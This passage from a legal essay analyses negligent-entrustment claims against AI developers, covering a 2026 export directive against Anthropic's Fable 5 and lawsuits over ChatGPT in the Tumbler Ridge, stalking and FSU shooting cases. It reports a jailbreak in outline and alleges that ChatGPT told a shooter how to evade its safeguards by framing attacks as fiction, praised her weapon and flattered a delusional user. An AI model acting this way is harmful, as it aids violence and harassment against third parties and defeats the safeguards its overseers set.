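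BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

Other parts of the rule rely on location instead of knowledge about a customer. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A government can reasonably restrict sales to a whole country because of this risk, but it is much harder to base an entrustment claim on it. In *Soto*, the Connecticut court refused to treat all civilian buyers of assault rifles as dangerous just because a few of their relatives were.

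### Customers who only query a model

None of these general rules requires an AI developer to screen someone who only types questions into a chatbot. The January 2024 proposal covered cloud services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas a chatbot user sends text to software that the developer has chosen and controls.

The November 2026 rule does not cover ordinary users either. It applies to movements of chips and depends on where a company is headquartered, and a private person has no headquarters. A single user also needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power of 760 chips.

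A very large business customer is a harder case because the rule's wording doesn't settle whether heavy API use counts as access to computing power. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", and BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. The exception for recommender systems also suggests that everyday commercial use of AI can count, since otherwise BIS would hardly need the exception. If a Chinese-owned app company sent enough requests through an API to keep more than 760 chips busy in an overseas data centre, BIS might say that the company had indirect access to them. The developer could reply that it was selling answers from its own model and never let the customer control the chips.

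According to Wiley, BIS has historically found no export when foreigners used software hosted on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, software licence key or controlled technology. The firm thinks the new rule narrows this position without ending it. An AI developer could still fail to meet the condition about controlled technology, because a model's answer might contain technical information that needs an export licence.

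The November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights. This weakens the argument that access to a model should count as an export because of the model's weights.

### The Fable 5 directive

Five months earlier, however, the government had used export control to restrict ordinary access to a model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received an order concerning two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day "to ensure compliance", but its other models stayed available.

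Some reports describe these events less precisely. ICTbusiness' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* says at one point that the directive required Anthropic to disable the models for all customers. By Anthropic's account, the order covered foreign nationals, and the company shut the models down completely to comply. The article also says that Anthropic did this because it would otherwise have had to verify every user's nationality. That is plausible, but Anthropic's statement does not give this reason or say whether the company could have separated American users from the rest.

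According to Anthropic's statement, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government acted because officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

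Anthropic also defended its monitoring, saying that probably no provider could prevent every jailbreak, so it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. For this reason it kept customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, although it lost some goodwill with customers by doing so. These precautions target what users do, whereas the order excluded people because of their citizenship.

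The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access began returning the next day, Stanciuc reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

The directive applied to one company's models for less than three weeks, so it did not create a general duty to check users' nationality. But it shows that the government was willing to treat hosted access as an export control matter, despite BIS's earlier opinions about remote software. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may be why the order covered foreigners already in the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access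 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality.

Citizenship checks would do little to prevent negligent entrustment, because a person's citizenship is almost no help in predicting whether they will hurt someone. But the checks would let a developer obey a similar order without cutting off everybody. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and the Americans among them also lost access because of an order about foreign nationals.

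## The Tumbler Ridge and stalking lawsuits: access after a warning

The Fable 5 directive excluded people because of their citizenship. Lawsuits filed in California in April 2026 concern two people who regained access to ChatGPT after OpenAI cut them off for how they used it. One opened a second account and later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI reopened the other's account, and he then allegedly kept using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend.

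Plaintiffs in entrustment cases often fail because the supplier had no grounds to fear the particular customer. The ammunition sellers in *Phillips*, for example, had no information that revealed the gunman's state of mind. OpenAI, by contrast, had allegedly singled out both of these users before the worst harm occurred. The difficult questions are therefore whether a company can "entrust" access to a chatbot, whether letting a banned user register again counts as supplying access, and whether the access caused the harm. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on any of these questions.

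### The second account in *M.G. v. Altman*

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations involving gun violence, but did not tell the police. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account thought she was a credible threat to people's physical safety and recommended telling the authorities in Canada. OpenAI's explanation is that the case fell below its threshold for a police report.

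*M.G. v. Altman*, filed in federal court in Northern California on 29 April 2026, makes the entrustment claim in its second cause of action (paragraphs 70 to 86). The complaint alleges that OpenAI flagged and closed Van Rootselaar's account, but that its published instructions let people with closed accounts register again. Van Rootselaar did so. On this theory, OpenAI supplied ChatGPT a second time to someone it already had reason to fear. The complaint pleads aiding and abetting separately.

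OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting. If so, nobody at the company knowingly let her back in, and the plaintiffs have to rely on both what OpenAI knew about her in June and its registration system's later failure to recognise her.

Section 390 of the Restatement concerns whether the user was likely to create an unreasonable risk of physical harm. OpenAI's decision not to call the police does not settle what it knew about that risk, because a company could reasonably think that a user falls short of its threshold for a police report and still have good reason to deny her the product. Closing the account doesn't prove the plaintiffs' case either, since companies also close accounts for breaches that endanger nobody. The two employees' alleged opinion is much better evidence of the risk than the closure.

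Her age may also matter, because § 390 lists youth among the reasons a person may be unsafe to supply. The judge handling the cases described the user as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". That statement would help the entrustment claim most if she made it in the first account, where OpenAI's reviewers could have read it.

### From seven lawsuits to 41

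Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, for a total of 37 (The New York Times, 2026). The new plaintiffs, including students, were present at the shooting, and they accused OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

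The province then sued in California as well. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The local school district has also sued, and McIntyre had counted 41 lawsuits by 19 November.

OpenAI responded in September with dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It said the shooting raised questions about policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools in British Columbia, and that the province's courts and jurors were "best suited" to assess them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also said that much of the evidence about causation is in the province, where a California court cannot compel witnesses to appear (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues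 Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*).

The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. They also said that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

On the entrustment claim, the plaintiffs have the better argument about what OpenAI knew, because the important witnesses are the people who read the conversations, decided to close the account and designed the registration system. OpenAI has the better argument about causation, because the people who knew or treated Van Rootselaar and the police officers who dealt with her are mostly in Canada. If the judge sends the cases there, a Canadian court would probably apply Canadian law, and the American entrustment precedents would carry much less weight.

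On 18 November OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss all the cases. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and raised a free-speech defence.

The duty-to-warn claim is separate from entrustment and concerns OpenAI's failure to warn. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the California rule from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. An entrustment claim avoids this dispute because it depends on OpenAI giving a dangerous person access.

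### The order on the chat logs

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. Judge Corley largely refused on 3 December, finding that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already reported many of the conversations.

According to The Canadian Press, OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation as reasons for sealing. The judge noted that the police had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT.

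She set the release for 8 December. The plaintiffs had themselves asked for some redactions, and she allowed those covering conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing those conversations under seal.

The order concerned public access and did not decide whether the claims were valid. Its reasoning about the Stored Communications Act could matter in later entrustment cases, because plaintiffs usually need the conversations to prove what a company knew. But the judge found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied, so another company could make a fuller argument that it does.

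### The restored account in *Doe v. OpenAI*

A woman filed suit as Jane Doe in San Francisco Superior Court on 9 April 2026. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), by her lawyers at Edelson PC, lists negligent entrustment first among six claims.

Doe's lawsuit describes a 53-year-old entrepreneur who used ChatGPT heavily for months and became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Doe, who had ended their relationship, urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT scored him "as a level 10 in sanity". He allegedly had it write dozens of clinical-looking reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. One report scored his integrity at 96 percent and hers at 26 percent.

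On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him that it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and later that day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no further appeals. On 29 August it restored his access and apologised, saying that it had deactivated the account incorrectly. The complaint alleges that a human member of the safety team reviewed the account and made this decision. One heading in the complaint puts the restoration two days after the deactivation, but another heading and the dates in the text give one day.

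OpenAI's email called the deactivation incorrect, which most likely means that the flag was wrong. The complaint's reading, that OpenAI withdrew the penalty but not its finding about weapons, is strained. Automated systems make such mistakes, and a man who wrote constantly about breathing and asphyxiation could plausibly have triggered the flag without planning an attack.

OpenAI could therefore say that a person had checked the account and found no danger. A jury might have to decide whether that belief was reasonable, as in the Vermont case about the borrowed car keys. The company would need to explain why it considered Thursday's careful review a mistake by Friday. Doe wants the court to forbid OpenAI from reversing safety flags without a documented reason. That would be stricter than the guidance for banks, which don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report.

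Doe's complaint alleges that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when the reviewer restored it in August. She has not seen the chat logs, and knows the titles from a screenshot that the man sent her around 25 September, about four weeks after the restoration. The screenshot can't show that the conversations existed when the account was restored. Elsewhere, the complaint uses the same titles as evidence that he became more dangerous after getting his account back.

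What OpenAI learned afterwards is easier to prove, because much of it is in emails. The man complained that he had not got his paid subscription back, and sent the company's trust and safety team a link to a report that named Doe. The team told him to check that he had logged into the right account. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he didn't have time to read them. OpenAI later restored the subscription.

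On 13 November Doe wrote to the same team. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied from its support address the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more.

This notice is the best evidence for Doe's entrustment claim. In it, she identified a particular person and explained the danger, as the mother did when she called the gun shop in *Delana*. Unlike the gun shop, OpenAI could check whether the story was true by opening the user's account. It had also deactivated that account eleven weeks earlier. Even if the August flag was a mistake, a reviewer who saw it beside Doe's letter had more reason to look closely.

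The man's threats became more explicit over the next two months. In late December he told Doe by voicemail that she did not have much time to avoid prison or get away "with your legs intact", and in January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies over bomb threats and an alleged armed assault. He was unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April 2026 a court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

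### The emergency order

The day after Doe sued, her lawyers at Edelson PC filed *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026). It asked the court to order OpenAI to keep the man off its products, make sure he had not opened new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn other potential victims and the police where he posed a threat, and hand over his chat logs.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April and to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

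OpenAI had already agreed to suspend the account, but the two sides disagree about when. The company said it did so on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe's lawyers say it offered the suspension on 9 April, after they told it they were going to court. OpenAI's version is also hard to reconcile with the notice Doe gave the previous November, unless "the situation" meant only the man's release. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*, the company said it had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts" and was reviewing her filing.

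Kahn's order gives little guidance on negligent entrustment. Doe argued only ordinary negligence in her application, relying on a California rule that people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. A judge deciding whether to grant an emergency order also weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm to each side. Doe said she was in immediate danger, while OpenAI would lose almost nothing by locking one account, so she needed only a modest legal case.

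Neither the result of the 6 May hearing nor any ruling on whether her complaint states a valid claim appears to have been reported.

### A thing under OpenAI's control

Doe's complaint calls ChatGPT a product that OpenAI "supplied", which fits § 390 of the Restatement, covering chattels. It also says that OpenAI controlled access because it could suspend, restrict, terminate or restore an account. This fits § 308, which covers things and activities under the supplier's control.

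Section 390 is the harder route, because a ChatGPT user receives no movable object and OpenAI could cite the Maine decision about the house. Doe also pleads that ChatGPT is a product under California's product liability law. A ruling that it is would help her, but it would not make ChatGPT a chattel. A court might be willing to hold companies liable for defective software but not to extend a rule about handing over objects.

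The facts fit § 308 much better. OpenAI closed both accounts, reopened one, and suspended it again within about a day of hearing from Doe's lawyers. OpenAI also seems to meet the control test in *Rice*. Doe's former boyfriend had lost all access while his account was closed, so OpenAI had reason to believe that refusing permission would stop him from using the service.

Van Rootselaar is a harder example because OpenAI refused permission and she used ChatGPT anyway. The company could argue that it did not control her access, but it ran the registration system that let her back in. In the same way, a car owner still controls the car after taking away a drunk friend's keys but leaving a spare set on the table.

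Even if a court accepted all this, Section 390 covers only physical harm, and Doe's injuries are mainly panic attacks, fear and damage to her reputation. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy (a blog written mostly by law professors), doubts most of her claims because courts usually allow negligence claims for purely emotional harm only in a narrow range of cases. The post suggests that negligent defamation might be viable instead, because the reports allegedly contained damaging falsehoods about her, but her complaint did not include that claim.

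This objection is probably a greater threat to Doe's case than the chattel question. It would not affect the families of those killed at Tumbler Ridge or anyone Van Rootselaar wounded, but it could affect some of the survivors who sued in September, if they witnessed the shooting without suffering bodily injury. The province and the school district would probably need another basis for recovering their losses.

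### When a banned user registers again

OpenAI clearly supplied ChatGPT to Doe's former boyfriend, because it decided to give him his account back. The gas station clerk in *Morris* also refused a drunk customer at first and then served him. If the August restoration was a reasonable mistake, Doe can still rely on the duty in *Casebolt* to end an entrustment once it becomes dangerous. Her complaint covers both possibilities by pleading a duty of care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access".

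No employee made a similar decision at Tumbler Ridge, but automation does not change who supplied the service. OpenAI's computers created the second account and answered each message sent through it. OpenAI could therefore argue only weakly, it seems, that it merely failed to keep a banned person out and that the law seldom punishes a failure to prevent someone else's wrongdoing. Zipcar also supplied a car to the drunk student without any employee dealing with him, and it won because it had no duty to detect that he was drunk.

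Knowledge is therefore harder for the plaintiffs to prove than supply. OpenAI had reason to fear Van Rootselaar, but it may have had no reason to know that the new account was hers. Under a "reason to know" test, much depends on what the two accounts had in common. If they shared a telephone number, payment card or device, a jury could find that OpenAI already had enough information to recognise her. If she gave entirely new details, OpenAI probably did not have enough.

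The plaintiffs would then need the stricter "should know" test, under which OpenAI might have had to look for her. Even without a statute, California courts have expected a supplier who already knows something alarming to inquire further, and the June flag arguably gave OpenAI that knowledge.

Suppose a rental company bans a customer after he shows up drunk to return a car. A week later he books another with a different email address, and the company never compares new bookings with its list of banned customers. In *Flores*, Enterprise did not have to search external driving records for signs that an apparently fit customer was dangerous. The company in this example would only have to check its own records for someone it had already banned. A court could require that without requiring companies to investigate every new customer.

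The published instructions could help the plaintiffs by suggesting that OpenAI expected people with closed accounts to return, and by making it harder for the company to say that Van Rootselaar evaded a ban it was trying to enforce. They would damage OpenAI's defense if they covered people banned over violent conversations, but would prove little if they were meant only for people who had deleted their own accounts.

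OpenAI may respond by citing the passage in *Osborn* about suppliers who know that some customers will misuse a product. But that passage concerned all of a rental company's customers. Users banned over violence are a much smaller group, which OpenAI identified when it banned them.

The Doe case offers some evidence that a company can look for returning users. In April 2026 OpenAI's lawyers offered to suspend the existing account of Doe's former boyfriend and take steps to stop him from opening new ones. Two months earlier, in a letter to the Canadian government about changes to its safety practices, the company had promised to "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards". Neither statement shows how well such measures work. A determined person can borrow a phone or use a friend's card, but negligence law would require only reasonable efforts.

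### Whether the access caused the harm

In the Tennessee gasoline case, the plaintiffs could use measurements of the drunk driver's fuel to show that he would not have reached the crash site without the store's help, but nobody can measure the effect of a conversation with an AI model.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' most natural argument is that the police would have stopped Van Rootselaar if OpenAI had called them. That argument supports the duty-to-warn claim but offers little support for the entrustment claim. To prove that the second account caused the shooting, the plaintiffs have to show what would probably have happened if OpenAI had kept her off ChatGPT and told nobody. She might have used another company's chatbot, or attacked the school without using one.

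Evidence that ChatGPT helped with the preparations would make their case much stronger. According to The Canadian Press, *Mother Jones* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. In September the magazine had reported that ChatGPT gave her advice on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The weapons conversations that Judge Corley is keeping sealed may contain more evidence of this kind.

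The dates of these conversations matter. Anything Van Rootselaar typed before June 2025 may help to prove what OpenAI knew, but it cannot have resulted from the second account. Later conversations may show how the renewed access contributed to the attack, but OpenAI says it did not know about that account at the time. The plaintiffs probably need evidence of clear warnings in the first account and practical help in the second. They would also have to connect that help to the shooting, for instance by showing that she used the device.

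OpenAI will probably also point to what her doctors, the police or the school could have done. That would not necessarily excuse the company, because an injury can have several causes and a supplier can be liable even when the user commits a deliberate crime. But the argument could still persuade a jury that ChatGPT played only a minor part.

Doe can show a more direct connection for some of her injuries. ChatGPT allegedly wrote the reports that humiliated her, and did so faster than her former boyfriend could have alone. But her November notice said that he had been using it against her for seven months, or since about April 2025. OpenAI's restoring his account at the end of August cannot have caused the harm done before then. The chat logs should show which reports came later.

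The threats are harder to attribute to ChatGPT. He could leave a voicemail or send a text without a chatbot. On 31 December he allegedly sent Doe and her family a message suggesting that she might be dead, which he had used ChatGPT to convert into Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters. Free software can do the same conversion. The complaint therefore also argues that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and that the apology for closing his account convinced him he had been right. Both claims are plausible, but he was seriously ill and might have got worse anyway.

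Doe also has to connect her injuries to the danger that OpenAI knew about. In August its system had flagged the man for mass-casualty weapons, but he harmed Doe by stalking her. OpenAI could argue under § 34 of the Restatement (Third) that stalking was a different risk from the one that made its conduct careless. It could not make that argument about stalking after 13 November, when she told the company what he was doing to her. Her entrustment claim is therefore strongest for the roughly two months between that notice and his arrest.

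## The Florida State University lawsuit: knowledge from conversations alone

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of the food service company Aramark, who was on campus for work. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in the Northern District of Florida on 10 May 2026. Her entrustment claim depends on what Ikner typed to OpenAI's chatbot. The complaint does not allege that OpenAI had ever flagged or closed his account, as it had in the Tumbler Ridge and stalking cases, or that anyone had warned the company about him.

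Ikner, who was a student at the university, has pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that his trial was due to begin on 19 October and that the evidence includes more than 200 AI messages.

### What Ikner allegedly discussed

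The *Complaint* by Joshi's lawyers (Bell, Francis, Sellers and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of chats over several months. Many were ordinary, about homework, exercise, dating and clothes. Ikner also told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied, and it advised him to see a therapist. He asked many questions about suicide, and ChatGPT gave him the standard hotline message twice.

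Other conversations were about Hitler, political violence and assassination attempts against Donald Trump. In the month before the attack he discussed several school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified the guns and explained how to use them. He asked how many deaths would bring national news coverage, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at FSU, and what would happen to the shooter.

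The complaint argues that the conversations together would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning an attack. It does not allege that he ever told ChatGPT so. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) considers the questions separately and finds each unremarkable. Most people who contemplate suicide do not become mass shooters, and someone afraid of a school shooting might well ask what would follow one. Both points are true, but they don't answer the complaint's argument about the conversations as a whole. Someone who had read the whole log by the morning of 17 April would have had good reason to worry. But the important messages are much easier to pick out after the attack than they would have been beforehand, among hundreds of others.

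Some descriptions of the chats go further than the messages quoted in the complaint. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors said ChatGPT advised Ikner on the place and time that would allow for the most victims. In the quoted exchange, he asked only when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT replied with the union's lunch hours and social events. The prosecutors may be referring to other messages. The difference matters because a question that mentioned victims would have revealed much more about his intentions.

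### Count VI

Negligent entrustment is the sixth of the complaint's eight counts (paragraphs 239 to 248). The complaint says that OpenAI had to take reasonable care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it knew or should have known were likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm. It says OpenAI controlled access because it could suspend, restrict, terminate or restore accounts. Ikner's questions and the answers he received allegedly gave OpenAI "actual or constructive knowledge" that he was using ChatGPT dangerously and in breach of its usage policies. The complaint argues that OpenAI, by letting him keep his access, supplied its product to someone likely to hurt others.

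The phrase about providing, restoring or continuing access also appears in Jane Doe's complaint, filed a month earlier, and it fits her case better. As far as Joshi alleges, OpenAI never took away Ikner's access, so it never restored it. OpenAI presumably knew nothing about him when it first provided access. Joshi's claim therefore depends on OpenAI having continued his access.

The Colorado decision in *Casebolt* supports a duty to end an entrustment that has become dangerous, but it does not bind a court applying Florida law. Joshi could avoid relying on it by arguing that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again each time it answered a message, much as the gas station in *Morris* supplied the drunk driver again when it made the second sale.

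She also has to deal with § 390's limit to chattels. The complaint argues that ChatGPT is "akin to a tangible product" because it has an icon, takes up storage on a device and responds to swipes, and it calls the software "personal and moveable". This argument is meant for Florida's product liability law, but it would also help under § 390. It is not very convincing, because the app on Ikner's phone or computer only displayed the answers, while the model that wrote them stayed on OpenAI's computers. The complaint's statement that OpenAI "retains control" of ChatGPT fits § 308 much better. But the Florida Supreme Court relied on § 390 in *Kitchen*, so Joshi's best Florida precedent concerns the section that fits her facts less well.

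### OpenAI's response

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and owed no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI also raised a free-speech defence. Joshi replied in October that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

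As in the Tumbler Ridge cases, the argument about warnings does little to weaken the entrustment claim. The argument about knowledge could weaken it much more.

Reese Gourley, a student from Pennsylvania who was shot in the attack, also sued OpenAI and its affiliates in federal court in August, seeking punitive damages and compensation for physical injuries, as Sutton reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). A lawyer for Betty Morales, whose husband Robert was the other man killed, had also announced a suit, according to MCAC's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*.

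By October the federal court had three suits over the shooting, and OpenAI asked it to dismiss them all. OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. No ruling on these motions appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### "Should have known" under a "reason to know" rule

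In Count VI, Joshi repeatedly alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known" about Ikner. That test is easier to meet than the "reason to know" test in § 390, the section Florida's highest court relied on.

Under a "should know" test, she could use evidence of what OpenAI might have found by looking. The complaint alleges that OpenAI already knew about safeguards including software that classifies a user's intent, a memory system that tracks signs of risk across conversations, and a procedure for passing ambiguous cases to a human moderator. If such tools would have identified Ikner at reasonable cost, a jury could find that a careful company would have used them and discovered the danger.

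Under a "reason to know" test, the same evidence matters much less, because OpenAI would not have had to build a better system for finding dangerous users. Joshi would have to show that OpenAI already had the necessary facts.

The wording alone should not defeat the entrustment claim, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss looks mainly at the facts alleged. But the complaint alleges no fact about Ikner that any OpenAI employee knew before the shooting. Its list of safeguards fits better in the ordinary negligence count, which alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly. A judge could dismiss the entrustment count for lack of knowledge and still let the negligence count proceed.

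### Does processing a message mean knowing what it says?

The complaint's "thinking human" resembles the reasonable person in the "reason to know" test, who draws inferences from the facts a supplier already has. The harder question is whether OpenAI "had" information stored on its computers that no employee had read.

Joshi can argue that it did, because the messages were all stored under one account, unlike the scattered purchases in *Phillips*, and OpenAI's software used them to write its answers. A few days before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian, which would mean it carried at least some information from one conversation to another.

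OpenAI is more like a gun shop that takes orders by voicemail than the telephone company that carries the messages, because it uses what people type to decide what to give them. Suppose the shop's software transcribes each message and prints a shipping label, and no employee listens to the recordings. A customer orders a pistol and says whom he wants to shoot. If the shop said it didn't know his plan, a court would probably be unpersuaded, because the shop chose to act on the message without reading it. The telephone company would have a much better excuse.

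But the customer in this example states his plan in one sentence, whereas Ikner's alleged plan becomes visible only when someone puts together messages from several months. A company can have all the information without any person or software having inferred the plan from it.

OpenAI can also argue that a company knows things through its people. When Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April, he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". If ChatGPT were a person, it might also count as an employee whose knowledge could be attributed to OpenAI. Because it is software, Joshi needs another reason to attribute the contents of the chats to the company. *Phillips* gives OpenAI some support, because the sellers processed the gunman's orders automatically and the judge did not treat them as knowing that he was dangerous,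 but an order for ammunition reveals much less than months of conversation.

OpenAI's best argument is that if processing a message always counted as knowing its contents, the company would have reason to know everything its users had ever typed. It could act on that knowledge only by monitoring everyone, so the "reason to know" test would impose a duty to investigate, which the test is supposed to exclude.

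The opposite rule, which would count only what a human had read, would also be unsatisfactory because it would reward the "self-blinding" that export regulators warn against. A court could reasonably adopt a rule between these two, under which a company has reason to know about a danger once software it uses to look for that danger has raised an alert. Even if no employee had read the alert, the company would have looked for the information and obtained it.

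Joshi currently has no such alert. She alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT "did not flag and escalate the conversation for human review". This helps her show that the system was badly designed but weakens her claim that OpenAI knew about Ikner. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, so the allegation alone does not end the entrustment count. The closest thing to an alert is the hotline message, which suggests that the software twice detected a risk of suicide, but she has to prove that OpenAI knew about a different danger.

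OpenAI's internal records could change this. According to Claims Journal (2026), OpenAI says that it teaches its models to turn down requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", and that it contacts the police if a conversation points to a credible and imminent danger. It must therefore have some way of noticing such conversations. If its records show that safety software gave Ikner's messages a high score for violence and nobody reviewed them, her case would be much stronger.

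### When OpenAI would have had to act

Even if the messages count as knowledge, Joshi has to say when OpenAI knew enough. The clearest warnings came on the morning of the attack, when Ikner asked about a shooting at his own university and about what happens to the shooter, but by then he already had the guns.

The complaint says he reached a campus parking garage at about 11:00 and began the attack at about 11:57. Just before getting out of the car, he allegedly asked ChatGPT how to load and operate the shotgun. The shotgun failed to fire, and he went back for a handgun, which he used to kill Chabba. So the help he received after the clearest warnings concerned the gun that did not work. ChatGPT had allegedly explained the handgun too, but the complaint gives no date for that conversation.

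Closing Ikner's account a month earlier, when he was discussing past school shootings, would have denied him much more help, but OpenAI had much weaker grounds for fearing him then. Plenty of people discuss Columbine with a chatbot, and software that treated them all as dangerous would produce many false alarms. Joshi needs a date by which the warnings were already strong but Ikner had not yet received some of the useful answers.

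### Facts that anyone could look up

According to Reason, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information available "across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged illegal activity. In an entrustment claim, the public availability of the answers does not affect what OpenAI knew. If Ikner's questions showed that he was dangerous, they did so whatever the answers were. Pusateri's point about public sources is an argument about causation, that Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere and so refusing him would not have saved anyone.

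That is probably right on some points. Ikner was a student at the university and could have guessed that the student union is busy at lunchtime. Gun manuals and videos explain how to load a shotgun. A gun shop could similarly argue that a customer it refused would have gone to another shop, but the gun it sold would still be the one used in the shooting. ChatGPT's answers played no physical part in the shooting, and the same facts from a search engine would have been just as useful to him.

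The argument is weaker if ChatGPT did more than state facts. The complaint alleges that it flattered Ikner, endorsed his view that he was sane and rational, and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. A search engine does not give that kind of personal approval. However, the three answers quoted at length are all factual, covering news coverage, the student union's busy hours and the aftermath of a shooting. The complaint quotes no message in which ChatGPT approved of violence. The full logs may contain one, which would make Joshi's case on causation much stronger.

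### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". It is the main reason that people injured by a user's post on a social network usually cannot sue the network. The protection does not cover information that the company itself helped create.

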